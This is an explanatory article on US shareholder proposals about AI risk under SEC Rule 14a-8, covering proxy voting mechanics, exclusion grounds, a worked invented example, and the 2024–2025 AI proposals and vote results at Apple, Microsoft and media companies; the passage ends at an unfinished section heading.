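# Shareholder Proposals on AI Risk and the US Proxy Rules That Govern Them

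## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot and what a vote can do

A shareholder proposal is a request or demand that an investor puts to a vote of a company's shareholders, usually at the annual meeting. Since 2023, investors in Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Palantir and other US companies have used such proposals to ask for reports on the risks of artificial intelligence or for closer board oversight of it. Proposals usually reach the ballot through Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency overseeing US securities markets, adopted in 1942. Under the rule, a public company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its voting materials at its own expense.

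The SEC has proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, September 16, 2026). According to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), which calls on Congress to oppose the repeal, public comments closed on November 20 and the SEC had not held a final vote as of December 1. This section describes the rule as it stood in early December 2026, when it was still in force.

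### Why nearly everyone votes by proxy

A share of common stock normally carries one vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect directors, approve mergers and changes to the corporate charter, and give an advisory opinion on executives' pay. State law makes the board, not the shareholders, responsible for managing the company, and the board delegates the daily work to executives.

Shareholders originally had to attend a company's meeting to vote, unless the company's own documents provided otherwise. That became impractical in the late nineteenth century, when large companies had owners all over the country. Between 1870 and 1900, nearly every state gave shareholders the right to vote by proxy, that is, to authorize someone else to vote their shares. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a primer for members of the US Congress, explains that companies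 then began sending out proxy cards themselves, partly because state law requires a minimum number of shares to take part before a meeting can do business. Many of those cards gave management sweeping authority, sometimes for years, and shareholders did not always learn what would be voted on. Congress responded in 1934 by giving the SEC power over how proxies are solicited.

Today a company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which lists and explains the matters to be voted on, with a card or online form for marking a choice on each. A company official then casts the votes as marked, so management has almost all the voting instructions before the meeting opens. The SEC started from this fact in 1942 when it reasoned that a proxy statement omitting a proposal management knew about would mislead the people returning their cards.

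A shareholder can still raise a matter at the meeting itself without Rule 14a-8, as a "floor proposal", but it is unlikely to pass. Shareholders who have already sent in their proxy cards have had no chance to mark a choice on it. Management can vote those shares against the proposal if its proxy statement describes the matter and says how management will vote. This power to vote proxies on matters for which shareholders gave no instruction is called discretionary voting authority. To block its use, the proponent (the shareholder who files the proposal) has to prepare a separate proxy statement and card, file them with the SEC, and send them to holders of enough shares to pass the proposal. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, by Ising, Mueller and colleagues, describes how the AFL-CIO, the US labor federation, and the United Mine Workers did this in 2024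 for five non-binding proposals at Warrior Met Coal. They sent materials to holders of at least half the stock, and the company then had to list the proposals on its own card if it wanted to vote its proxies on them.

Two national labor organizations could afford that, but most proponents could not. If a company has a million shareholders and each packet costs $2 to print and mail, writing to all of them costs $2 million before legal fees. A proponent who needs to reach only half the votes can concentrate on large institutions and spend far less on postage, but still has to pay for drafting and filing. Under Rule 14a-8, the proponent pays almost nothing beyond the price of the stock, and the company pays the rest. McRitchie reports that the SEC estimates repealing the rule would save companies roughly $49,000 per proposal.

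The proxy rules, including the shareholder proposal rule, cover only companies with stock on a national exchange and those above certain thresholds of assets and shareholders. Shareholders of a privately held AI developer below those thresholds therefore cannot use the rule to put a proposal on a ballot.

### Who may file, and by when

The text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, takes the form of thirteen questions and answers addressed to the would-be proponent. Since a 2020 amendment there have been three ways to qualify. A shareholder must have continuously held voting stock worth at least:

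- $2,000 for three years,
- $15,000 for two years, or
- $25,000 for one year.

Before the 2020 amendments, a shareholder could file after holding $2,000 of stock, or 1% of the company, for one year. The sums required are still small, so the main hurdle for most individuals is the holding period. Someone with $10,000 in a company must now wait three years instead of one. Investors who buy at a company's initial public offering cannot file in the first twelve months, however large their stake. Shareholders also may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold, which would otherwise let small investors file sooner. In 2025 a federal district court rejected a lawsuit against the amendments.

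The proponent must promise to keep the required stock through the meeting and offer times to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. Each person may submit one proposal per company per meeting. The proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words, but the rule sets no word limit on the company's printed reply. Someone must present the proposal at the meeting. If the proponent fails to do so without good cause, or breaks the promise to hold the stock, the company may leave out all of that person's proposals for the next two calendar years.

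For a regular annual meeting, the company must receive the proposal at least 120 calendar days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If the proposal has a defect that can be fixed, such as missing proof of ownership, the company has 14 days to notify the proponent, who then has 14 days to correct it.

### What a company may leave out

A proposal that meets all these conditions can still fail on its subject. The rule lists thirteen grounds.

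| Ground | When a company may use it |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper under state law | State law does not treat the subject as a proper one for shareholder action |
| 2. Violation of law | Carrying out the proposal would make the company break the law |
| 3. Violation of proxy rules | The text contains materially false or misleading statements, or otherwise breaks the proxy rules |
| 4. Personal grievance | The proposal serves a private claim or interest that other shareholders do not share |
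| 5. Relevance | The operations in question make up under 5% of assets, net earnings and gross sales, and have no other significant link to the business |
| 6. Absence of power | The company could not carry it out |
| 7. Ordinary business | The proposal deals with day-to-day management |
| 8. Director elections | The proposal would remove a director mid-term, question a nominee's competence or character, or otherwise could affect the coming election |
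| 9. Conflict | The proposal directly conflicts with one the company is putting to the same meeting |
| 10. Substantial implementation | The company has already substantially done what the proposal asks |
| 11. Duplication | Another proponent got in first with substantially the same proposal for the same ballot |
| 12. Resubmission | Shareholders recently voted on the same subject and gave it too little support |
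| 13. Dividends | The proposal asks for a specific dividend |

The most natural ground for excluding an AI proposal is ordinary business, since deciding how to build and use software looks like management's daily work. Apple tried this argument in 2024. Companies can also argue substantial implementation, because large technology companies already publish much about their AI principles and can say that a further report would repeat it. The duplication ground matters when several groups file on AI in the same year, because only the first proposal a company receives is sure of a place on the ballot.

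A company that wants to leave out a proposal must file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 calendar days before it files its final proxy statement, and must send the proponent a copy at the same time. The company has the burden of proving that it may exclude the proposal.

Until November 2025, SEC staff reviewed most of the resulting disputes. The company framed its exclusion notice as a request for a no-action letter, an informal reply saying whether staff would recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The proponent could answer but did not have to. Staff considered only the grounds the company had raised, not whether the proposal was a good idea. They replied that there appeared to be some basis for the exclusion, that they were unable to concur in it, or that they expressed no view, for example because the same arguments were before a court. Sometimes they gave the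 proponent seven days to fix a small defect, such as by turning a binding demand into a request. Companies sent more than 378 of these requests in the 2025 season, by the count of Ising and colleagues. The letters were not binding, and the losing side could go to court, but the Congressional Research Service found that most companies and proponents treated the staff's answer as final. Staff stopped giving substantive answers to most requests in November 2025 and stopped answering altogether on August 14, 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026), but companies must still file the notice.

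Under the old system, small differences in wording could determine whether staff let a company leave out a proposal. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14* (2001) compares two proposals about independent directors on board committees, which the companies opposed with similar arguments. Staff let PG&E leave out a bylaw that would have filled all future openings with independent directors, but did not let General Motors leave out a request for a transition to independent directors "as openings occur". Experienced proponents learned to word their proposals to pass staff review, and the requests for AI reports that later reached the ballot follow that drafting tradition.

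### What a vote without legal force can do

Nearly all shareholder proposals, about 98% in a typical season by some estimates, are precatory, meaning that they request action and do not bind the board even if a majority votes for them. They take this form because state law reserves management to the board, so a proposal that orders the board to act risks being improper, the first ground in the table. Under a note in the rule, a recommendation is presumed proper unless the company shows otherwise. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins questioned that presumption in October 2025.

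A board can therefore decline to publish an AI risk report even if 90% of votes favor one. Any influence the vote has comes from what shareholders and others may do next.

Shareholders can vote against the directors. In 2005 few large companies required a director to win a majority; under the older plurality standard, a candidate without an opponent needs only a single vote. By 2017 nearly 90% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had adopted some form of majority voting. Almost all of these companies let the board refuse a losing director's resignation, so a director can lose the vote and stay on the board. Still, few directors want to rely on their colleagues to keep their seats.

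Proxy advisors, the firms that recommend to investors how to vote, add pressure on boards even when a proposal gets well under 50% support. The two main ones are ISS and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis's 2025 guidelines call for the board to respond with some engagement and disclosure once a proposal passes 30% support. A board that doesn't respond risks a negative recommendation on its own members.

A proposal can bring publicity even if it loses badly. The company must print the request and normally prints its reasons for opposing it, so an AI proposal can lead a board to publish its position for the first time. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* describes these documents as an important source for journalists and researchers who investigate companies.

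A proposal can also have an effect before any vote. Its proponent may withdraw it in return for a promise, often to disclose something, and the company then avoids both the vote and printing the proponent's argument. The Congressional Research Service compares these settlements to contracts, but notes that the SEC does not supervise them, no central record exists, and many stay private. A withdrawn AI proposal may have won a useful report, or only a meeting and a letter. In 2021, a record year, proponents withdrew 49% of all environmental and social proposals. Vote tallies therefore leave out part of what the rule achieves, possibly a large part, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

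How much shareholder proposals change companies depends on the request. Proponents have changed corporate governance a great deal. In 2014, less than 1% of S&P 500 companies had "proxy access", which lets large long-term holders put their own board candidates on the company's proxy card. After a campaign of proposals, 85% had it in 2024. The share of those companies with staggered boards, whose directors stand for election only every few years, fell from 61% in 2002 to 12% in 2022. These were standard requests about voting rights that a company could grant by changing its bylaws or charter, and large investors broadly favored them. A request to disclose the risks of a product line is closer to the environmental and social proposals. Median support for those sat in the middle single digits from 2000 to 2008, climbed during the 2010s, peaked in 2021 and was falling when AI proposals arrived.

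### An imaginary AI proposal, from filing to count

Harlow Systems is an invented company with one billion shares of a single class. A retired engineer who has held about $4,000 of its stock since 2020 wants the board to publish a yearly report on the risks of the company's AI products. The year is 2024, so SEC staff are still answering companies' letters about excluding proposals.

Harlow sent out its last proxy statement on April 10, 2024. The deadline for new proposals is 120 days before the anniversary of that date, which is December 11, 2024. She emails her 480-word proposal on December 3 and offers times to talk between December 13 and January 2. On December 13 the company tells her that her broker's letter proves ownership only up to November 29, four days before she filed. The company could exclude the proposal because of this gap unless she sends a corrected letter by December 27,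 which she does.

At a meeting on December 19 Harlow offers to add a paragraph about AI to its annual report if she withdraws. She declines. The company plans to file its new proxy statement on April 10, 2025, which makes January 20 the last day for an exclusion notice. It files on January 10, citing ordinary business and substantial implementation. She replies two weeks later, and in early March staff write that they are unable to concur. By March 11, thirty days before filing, Harlow must show her its statement in opposition. Both texts go out to shareholders on April 10. (In the 2027 season no letter would come from staff, and if Harlow went ahead with the exclusion she would have to sue.)

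She presents the proposal at the annual meeting on May 22. The count is 180 million shares for, 520 million against and 20 million abstaining. Another 120 million are broker non-votes, which are shares that brokers may not vote on a matter like this because the owners gave no instructions. The remaining 160 million were not represented at the meeting. Harlow's founder holds 150 million shares and votes them all against.

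How much support did she get? Several answers are arithmetically correct.

| Votes for, as a share of | Millions of shares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 180 ÷ 700 | 25.7% |
| Votes for and against, plus abstentions | 180 ÷ 720 | 25.0% |
| All shares in existence | 180 ÷ 1,000 | 18.0% |
| Votes for and against, without the founder | 180 ÷ 550 | 32.7% |

The first line is the method SEC staff set out in their 2001 bulletin for deciding whether a proposal may be resubmitted, and "support" has that meaning here unless the text says otherwise. Companies often publish the second figure because their bylaws give an abstention the same effect as a vote against. Proponents prefer the last, which measures support among outside holders, meaning shareholders other than founders and insiders who have special voting power or, as here, an unusually large stake. That figure is often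 an estimate because companies report vote totals but not who cast the votes. The choice of method matters here because her proposal misses a 30% mark on the first line and clears it on the last.

For the resubmission test only the first figure counts. A company may leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject as one that went to a vote in the previous five calendar years, if the latest vote fell within the previous three and support was below

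- 5%, where the subject had come up once in those five years,
- 15%, where it had come up twice, or
- 25%, where it had come up three or more times.

The engineer can file again for 2026 because her proposal won 25.7% of the vote. If it had won 4%, Harlow could have excluded proposals on the same subject from 2026 through 2028. The rule applies no matter who files, so Harlow could also have excluded a better-drafted proposal on that subject from a pension fund.

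The higher thresholds can exclude proposals with considerable support. Suppose her proposal gets 20% of the vote in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027. That meets the first two thresholds but not the third, so Harlow can keep the subject off the ballot until 2031. Under the thresholds in force before the 2020 amendment (3%, 6% and 10%), she could have resubmitted it every year.

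## Apple, 2024: a request for an AI report and the ordinary business exclusion

In September 2023 the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, a pension trust of the US labor federation, sent Apple a shareholder proposal asking for a report on its use of artificial intelligence. Apple tried to exclude the proposal from its 2024 ballot, arguing that it concerned ordinary business. SEC staff declined to support the exclusion, and in February 2024 the proposal won 37.5% support. A year later the staff replaced the test under which the proposal had reached the ballot.

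### The request and the Hollywood strikes

The SEC (2024) released the proposal together with both sides' letters about it. The funds asked Apple for a "transparency report" on how it used AI in its business, and for disclosure of any ethical guidelines for the technology. Apple would post the report on its website, spend no more than a reasonable amount on it, and leave out proprietary or privileged information. This was a light demand, since the funds did not ask Apple to adopt guidelines, and if it had none it could comply by saying so.

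The proponents were concerned about social harms, not the safety testing of AI models. Their supporting statement listed biased personnel decisions, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and "deep fake" media in elections. It also described the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of five principles for automated systems.

Two Hollywood strikes in 2023 explain the timing of the proposal. The Writers Guild of America was on strike from May 2 to September 27, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, from July 14 to November 9. Both were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios. Pay was a central issue, but writers also feared that studios would have software draft scripts, and actors feared that studios would scan them once and reuse their likenesses. The writers' settlement barred studios from requiring writers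 to use AI, and the actors' settlement required studios to obtain consent and pay for digital replicas.

Segal Marco Advisors, which represented the funds, sent Apple the proposal on September 12, while both unions were still on strike. The alliance also bargained for Apple, which makes films and television. The AFL-CIO filed AI proposals at six companies for the 2024 season, all of which owned studios in the alliance. The funds told Apple's shareholders that ethical guidelines could help avoid "costly labor disruptions". They also wrote that companies should not train AI on performers' work without consent, or use AI to create "literary material", the writers' contract's term for scripts and similar work.

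### When business counts as ordinary

Rule 14a-8(i)(7) lets a company omit a proposal about its "ordinary business operations". The SEC explained the phrase in a 1998 release, which both sides quoted in their letters. The exclusion leaves ordinary problems to management and the board because it is impractical for shareholders to solve them at an annual meeting. Whether it applies depends on two considerations.

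One consideration is the proposal's subject matter. Some tasks are so basic to running a company from day to day that shareholders could not practically oversee them directly. The SEC's examples are hiring and firing, deciding the quality and quantity of production, and choosing suppliers. The SEC makes an exception for proposals that focus on a sufficiently significant social policy issue, such as significant discrimination, because such an issue goes beyond day-to-day business and is appropriate for a shareholder vote. In 1992 SEC staff had let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel leave out a proposal on employment discrimination, and the 1998 release reversed that position.

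The other consideration is micromanagement. A company can exclude a proposal that probes "too deeply into matters of a complex nature" that shareholders as a group could not judge, for instance by demanding intricate detail or by fixing a deadline or method for a complex policy. The exception for significant issues does not apply to micromanagement, so a company can leave out a proposal on a subject of great public importance because of how its author drafted it.

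A proposal that asks only for a report can still be excluded as ordinary business. Until 1983, SEC staff generally did not treat requests for reports as ordinary business. The SEC then decided that this approach put form over substance, and staff have since considered the report's subject.

The rule does not define a "significant" issue, so the term's meaning has depended on guidance from the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff publish their interpretations in Staff Legal Bulletins. The bulletins have no legal force, and staff can replace them without a vote of the commissioners. Under bulletins issued from 2017, staff asked whether an issue was significant to the particular company. BCLP's *Excluding a Shareholder Proposal* (2021) explains that a company could exclude even a proposal on climate change if the proposal's link to its business was too weak.

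On November 3, 2021, staff rescinded three of those bulletins and issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14L. From then on they asked whether a proposal raised "issues with a broad societal impact", whatever the company. They also relaxed their view of micromanagement, so that a proposal could include detail or a timeline unless it was so granular that it inappropriately limited the board's discretion. To decide whether shareholders could understand a topic, staff would consider the available data, the extent of public discussion and any reference to an established national or international framework. The law firm Arnold & Porter predicted in *Corp Fin Issues Staff Legal Bulletin 14L* (2021) that companies would find it harder to exclude proposals on significant social policy. Bulletin 14L was in force when Apple asked to exclude the AI proposal.

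### Apple's argument and the staff's answer

Apple's lawyer, Ronald Mueller of Gibson Dunn, wrote to the SEC on October 23, 2023. He argued that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, from the Siri voice assistant to fall detection, so a report on its use could cover product research, supply chains, financial planning and building security. SEC staff had long allowed companies to omit proposals about their choice of technologies, and Mueller argued that Apple's use of AI was such a choice. Staff had let the utility PG&E omit a proposal favoring analog electricity meters over "smart" ones, and the railroad CSX omit one about converting its fleet to fuel cells.

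Mueller made similar arguments about the rest of the proposal. He said that ethical guidelines were a matter of general ethical conduct, on which staff had also allowed exclusions, and that bias and layoffs were workforce management, which the SEC itself had called ordinary. He conceded that certain uses of AI could raise significant social policy issues, but objected that the funds had not focused on any of them. He also argued that a report on every use of AI would micromanage the company, and compared it to requests that Verizon, American Express and Deere publish all their employee training materials.

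Segal Marco replied for the funds on November 20. To show that AI ethics was a significant public issue, it cited hearings in Congress and a database that listed 192 AI incidents and controversies in 2023. It linked each of the funds' concerns to a subject that staff had already accepted, such as plant closures at DuPont in 2000. Staff had also refused to let Amazon omit proposals on facial recognition in 2019, and to let Alphabet omit a proposal on the military and policing uses of its AI in 2022.

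In response to the micromanagement objection, Segal Marco explained that the funds had deliberately left "AI" and the scope of the report undefined so that the board could decide what to publish. Apple had attacked this vagueness as overbreadth, an objection that was hard to reconcile with its charge of micromanagement because Bulletin 14L tied micromanagement to limits on the board's discretion.

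On January 3, 2024, staff rejected both of Apple's arguments, saying that the proposal went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the company. They gave no further reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments persuaded them. Disney received the same answer that day about a similar AFL-CIO proposal, according to *Apple, Disney may not exclude AI* (Tonkovic, 2024). The AI letters Segal Marco had cited concerned particular systems, such as facial recognition, but in these two cases staff accepted a general question about a company's use of AI, which other proponents could ask almost any large company.

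### The board's case and the vote

Apple's directors then had to argue the merits, and in Apple's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) they said that existing policies already covered the social issues the funds had raised and that these issues were not unique to AI. They called the report too broad, likely to reveal competitive plans, and premature, since regulators around the world were still writing rules. To show its openness, the board cited Apple's human rights policy, a 2023 civil rights assessment by former Attorney General Eric Holder and his law firm, a website for machine learning research, and design guidelines for app developers. It also described efforts to make Siri understand more varieties of English and to make Face ID work across demographic groups.

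None of this was a set of ethical guidelines for AI, which the funds had asked about. Segal Marco had already noticed that Apple never told SEC staff it had "substantially implemented" the request, a claim Apple would have had to prove. Apple could tell shareholders that its policies were enough without proving it.

Some investors published their reasons for disagreeing. The asset manager Candriam accepted that Apple's policies broadly addressed the social topics but found that they did not specifically address harms from AI, according to the *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC* in the voting database of PRI, an investor network. Another manager, Anima, said the lack of disclosure kept shareholders from judging the risks. By contrast, Bowyer Research (2024) urged shareholders to vote against the proposal.

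Michael Forsythe, an Apple store employee, presented the proposal at the February 28 meeting, according to *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024). It won 37.5% of the votes cast, according to *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cave, O’Brien and Hearon, 2024), which compiled the figure from Form 8-K, the filing in which companies report voting results. Supporters included Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and Legal & General Investment Management. Sustainable Investor reported that they were Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders. Apple has no founder with special voting shares, so the result shows outside holders' support without adjustment. The vote also exceeded the 30% threshold in Glass Lewis's 2025 guidelines.

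### The same request at the media companies

In its version for media companies, the AFL-CIO asked each company to explain its board's role in overseeing AI, in addition to the company's use of the technology and any ethical guidelines. New York City's pension funds made a similar request at Paramount.

| Company | Proponent | Outcome in 2024 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | AFL-CIO | Voted on | 43.3% |
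| Apple | AFL-CIO | Voted on | 37.5% |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | AFL-CIO | Voted on | 24.0% |
| Paramount | New York City pension funds | Voted on | 2.4% |
| Disney | AFL-CIO | Withdrawn after agreement | no vote |
| Comcast | AFL-CIO | Withdrawn after agreement | no vote |

The Netflix proposal came within 6.7 percentage points of a majority. A nearly identical proposal at Warner Bros. Discovery received little more than half as much support. Neither the wording nor advice from Glass Lewis explains that gap, since Glass Lewis recommended voting for both proposals. Share ownership and shareholders' trust in each board must have mattered more, though the filings do not show how individual holders voted.

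Paramount's result is simpler to explain because one shareholder held about 77% of the votes, leaving at most 23% for outside holders. If the controlling shareholder voted against the proposal, as the result implies, at least a tenth of the outside votes favored it. That is still well below the support at Warner Bros. Discovery.

The AFL-CIO's sixth proposal, at Amazon, asked for a new board committee on the human rights risks of AI. Glass Lewis recommended against it, and it won 9.7% of the vote. Investors were much more willing to support requests for information than requests to change a board's structure.

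The withdrawals are harder to judge. In January, Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO's investment office had said that the staff's decisions could lead to agreements, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024). Disney reached one after losing its bid to exclude the proposal. Cave and colleagues say only that Disney and Comcast committed to improve disclosure about their use of AI, which is too general for an outsider to check whether either company kept its word.

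Another agreement from the same season was more specific, so it could be checked. SHARE, a Canadian group that represents investors, withdrew an AI proposal at the insurer UnitedHealth before it went to a vote. In return, UnitedHealth agreed to report within a quarter on its ethical guidelines, governance, guardrails and complaint procedures for AI. In May 2024, its sustainability report included a section on responsible AI that covered its principles, governance structure and an independent assessment. That was close to what SHARE had asked for.

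### What Apple published after losing no vote

SHARE credited the 37.5% result with leading Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to announce better disclosure later in 2024. That is a generous reading, because Cook mainly promised products when he told the February meeting that Apple would share its work on generative AI later in the year.

Apple made some disclosures after the vote. When it announced its Apple Intelligence features in June 2024, it published a technical article with four principles for responsible AI development and said that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data. In July it signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Eight months earlier, Segal Marco had told the SEC that fifteen other companies had endorsed them and Apple had not. The vote may have had little to do with the principles, since Apple had its own reasons to publish them when it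 launched a large AI product. The principles covered the models Apple built for customers and did not answer the funds' question about AI in Apple's own operations, such as personnel decisions.

Netflix, the company with the highest vote, told its production partners in guidance issued in 2025 not to use generative AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent. This met one of the unions' main concerns, but it came more than a year after the vote and was not a report to shareholders on the board's oversight.

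### The same proposal under the 2025 test

On February 12, 2025, a few weeks after the change of administration, staff replaced Bulletin 14L with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, though the text of the ordinary business rule had not changed. Gibson Dunn, which had argued Apple's case, wrote in *SEC Staff Reinstates Traditional Approach to Interpreting the Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2025) that many had seen 14L as an "open season" for shareholder proposals. Lewis and Foda, writing for a group that advises proponents, described the new bulletin in *Beyond the Pendulum* (2025) as a swing between administrations, back toward the approach of 2017 to 2020.

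Staff again judged whether a policy issue was significant company by company. They also restored their older, stricter guidance on micromanagement, under which a proposal can be excluded if it seeks intricate detail or imposes a specific strategy, method, outcome or timeline, even though the vote would not bind the board. *Shareholder Proposals Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M* (LaMothe, 2025) reprinted two climate proposals from 2019 as a guide. Staff let Devon Energy omit a request for annual reporting on short-, medium- and long-term emissions targets aligned with the Paris climate agreement, but did not let Anadarko omit a request for a report on "if, and how" it planned to reduce its contribution to climate change.

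The proposal to Apple easily met the standard in Bulletin 14L. AI ethics clearly had a broad societal impact by late 2023, and the funds did not need to show that the harms they listed were likely at Apple. They did not ask for a particular method, and they cited a national framework that shareholders could consult.

Bulletin 14M would have made the subject matter test much harder for the funds to pass. Apple's letter would have helped them, because Apple had called AI integral to virtually every product and could not easily have argued that the technology was peripheral. For the same reason, Apple could not have used the separate relevance exclusion. But staff would have asked whether the policy issues, rather than the technology, were significant to Apple. Apple had objected in 2023 that the funds did not show how some of their concerns would even arise in its operations, and that objection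 was reasonable in part. Election deepfakes and factory closures had little obvious connection to Apple's use of AI, though privacy had a strong one, and Segal Marco's reply mentioned concerns about Apple's period-tracking app. To be safe under 14M, the funds would have had to build the proposal around privacy or creative work and give evidence from Apple's products.

On micromanagement, the request looks more like Anadarko's than Devon's, since it set no targets and left the content to the board, so it should have survived under the text of the bulletin. But the staff were stricter in 2025. Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025) reports that they let companies omit lobbying disclosure proposals of a kind they had allowed since at least 2011. Apple's complaint that the report would cover its entire business might have succeeded that year. The proposal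 as the funds wrote it in 2023 would probably have been at serious risk of exclusion in 2025, and a narrower one would have had a fair chance of surviving.

### Apple's ballots in 2025 and 2026

Apple's next AI vote came on February 25, 2025, thirteen days after the new bulletin, which came too late to affect the printed ballot. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of Apple's unethical or improper use of outside data in developing AI. The proposal received 11.57% support, according to PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc*. That was less than a third of the 2024 figure, but the British voting research firm Manifest noted that it was the highest for any shareholder proposal at Apple in 2025.

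The later proposal came from a different kind of proponent and dealt mainly with training data, so the two votes do not measure a change of opinion on the same question. Four months after the 2024 vote, Apple had first published a statement that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. Morningstar Sustainalytics, a research firm that advises on votes, was satisfied by that statement and recommended voting against the later proposal, according to Morningstar's *What to Expect at Apple's Annual Meeting*.

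The low result could also have hurt the AFL-CIO. If the two proposals covered substantially the same subject, shareholders had now voted on it twice in five years, and 11.57% was below the 15% needed to bring it back. Apple could then have kept similar proposals off its ballot through 2028. The funds could have replied that the use of AI and the sourcing of data are different subjects, so the outcome of such a dispute is uncertain.

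For the 2026 meeting, Tulipshare, a British shareholder advocacy group, asked Apple to report on how AI and growing data center use might affect its long-term energy strategy. Apple asked SEC staff to agree that it could exclude the proposal as micromanagement, and Tulipshare withdrew it without a ruling in Apple's favor. The only shareholder proposal on the ballot that February sought an audit of Apple's ties to China. Apple reported 129 million votes for it and 8.9 billion against, or 1.4% support.

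## Microsoft, 2023 to 2026: repeated requests at a company without a controlling founder

Microsoft's shareholders, unlike Apple's, have voted more than once on some AI requests with nearly the same wording. Like Apple, Microsoft has no founder with extra voting power, so its results need no adjustment. No AI proposal at Microsoft has won more than about 36% of the vote. In the most disputed proposal, shareholders ask how well Microsoft prevents customers, including militaries, from misusing its AI and cloud services. It won 26.3% in 2025 and is on the ballot again for December 8, 2026.

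### Misinformation and training data, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Arjuna Capital, a US investment manager that often files proposals on social issues, asked Microsoft for a yearly report on false information that people create or spread with AI. The report would assess the risks to the company's operations and finances and to public welfare, describe Microsoft's plans to address the harms, and evaluate how well its efforts worked. Microsoft had added OpenAI's language models to its Bing search engine that February, and a US presidential election was a year away. The board replied that Microsoft already had programs against misinformation and already reported on them. The proposal won about 21% support in December 2023, a little over half the support that the AFL-CIO's broader proposal won at Apple less than three months later.

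Arjuna filed again in 2024, and the conservative National Legal and Policy Center filed the same request about outside training data that Apple's shareholders would vote on in February 2025. Despite the groups' political differences, their proposals follow the same template, asking for a report within a year of the meeting, updated annually, on risks to operations, finances and public welfare and on the company's response. In Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2024), the board recommended votes against both, again citing existing policies and reports. Shareholders approved neither, according to Microsoft's *Item 5.07. Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders*, but the training data proposal won about 36%.

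Financial risk probably explains the gap between that result and Arjuna's 21% the year before. The New York Times had sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. An investor with no interest in either group's politics could see how a report on data sources would help estimate the cost of such lawsuits. The cost of misinformation to Microsoft is much harder to estimate. Arjuna's proposal did not appear on the 2025 ballot.

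### Six proposals in 2025

Shareholders rejected all six shareholder proposals at the meeting on December 5, 2025. The counts below come from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025).

| Subject of the proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Abstaining (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers in countries of human rights concern | 1,407 | 3,713 | 64 | 27.5% |
| Human rights due diligence | 1,337 | 3,738 | 108 | 26.3% |
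| Use of outside data to train AI | 684 | 4,436 | 64 | 13.4% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 448 | 4,671 | 64 | 8.8% |
| Censorship risks of the European Security Program | 40 | 5,103 | 40 | 0.8% |
| Censorship risks in generative AI | 36 | 5,104 | 44 | 0.7% |

The training data request came back in almost the same form, as the text in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* shows, but lost nearly two-thirds of its support. It lost more than a billion votes, or about 15% of Microsoft's shares. Small investors do not hold that much between them, so some of the largest fund managers must have changed their votes. The lawsuits over training data continued, so the legal risk cannot explain the change. The same request had done even worse at Apple that February, so the 2024 result at Microsoft now looks like the exception.

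The proposal on generative AI and censorship asked how Microsoft oversees the risks of bias against religious or political views, and whether such bias could affect people's civil rights, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*. A companion proposal sought an audit of similar risks in a program that helps European governments with cybersecurity. Both received less than 1% of the vote.

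Support for four of the six subjects fell short of the resubmission thresholds, so Microsoft may leave them off its ballots through 2028.

The two human rights requests remained eligible. One, filed by an individual shareholder, asked for a report on the implications of placing data centers in countries of significant human rights concern. GeekWire reported that the proposal focused on Microsoft's expansion in Saudi Arabia and the risk that governments would use the technology for surveillance or repression. The other request, on human rights due diligence, concerned what customers do with the servers.

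### What the human rights proposal asks

Human rights due diligence is a company's ongoing work to find harm to people connected with its business, act on what it finds, and check whether its response worked. The standard comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding on companies, but Microsoft has said its human rights program aligns with them.

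Fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million of stock filed the proposal on July 1, 2025, according to their briefing for other investors, *Risky Business* (2025). They asked the board to publish a report "assessing the effectiveness of Microsoft's human rights due diligence" in preventing, identifying and addressing customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services that violates human rights or international humanitarian law (the law governing the conduct of war). Microsoft could omit proprietary information and keep the report's cost reasonable.

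Microsoft could comply with the proposal by assessing its own checks and publishing the result, without ending a contract or naming a customer. The Guiding Principles already call on companies to track how effective their responses are and to be prepared to communicate about them, so the proponents were asking Microsoft to meet a standard it had accepted. Including cloud services mattered because the most serious allegation concerned the storage of phone recordings, which an assessment of AI products alone could miss.

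### Two reviews of the same customer

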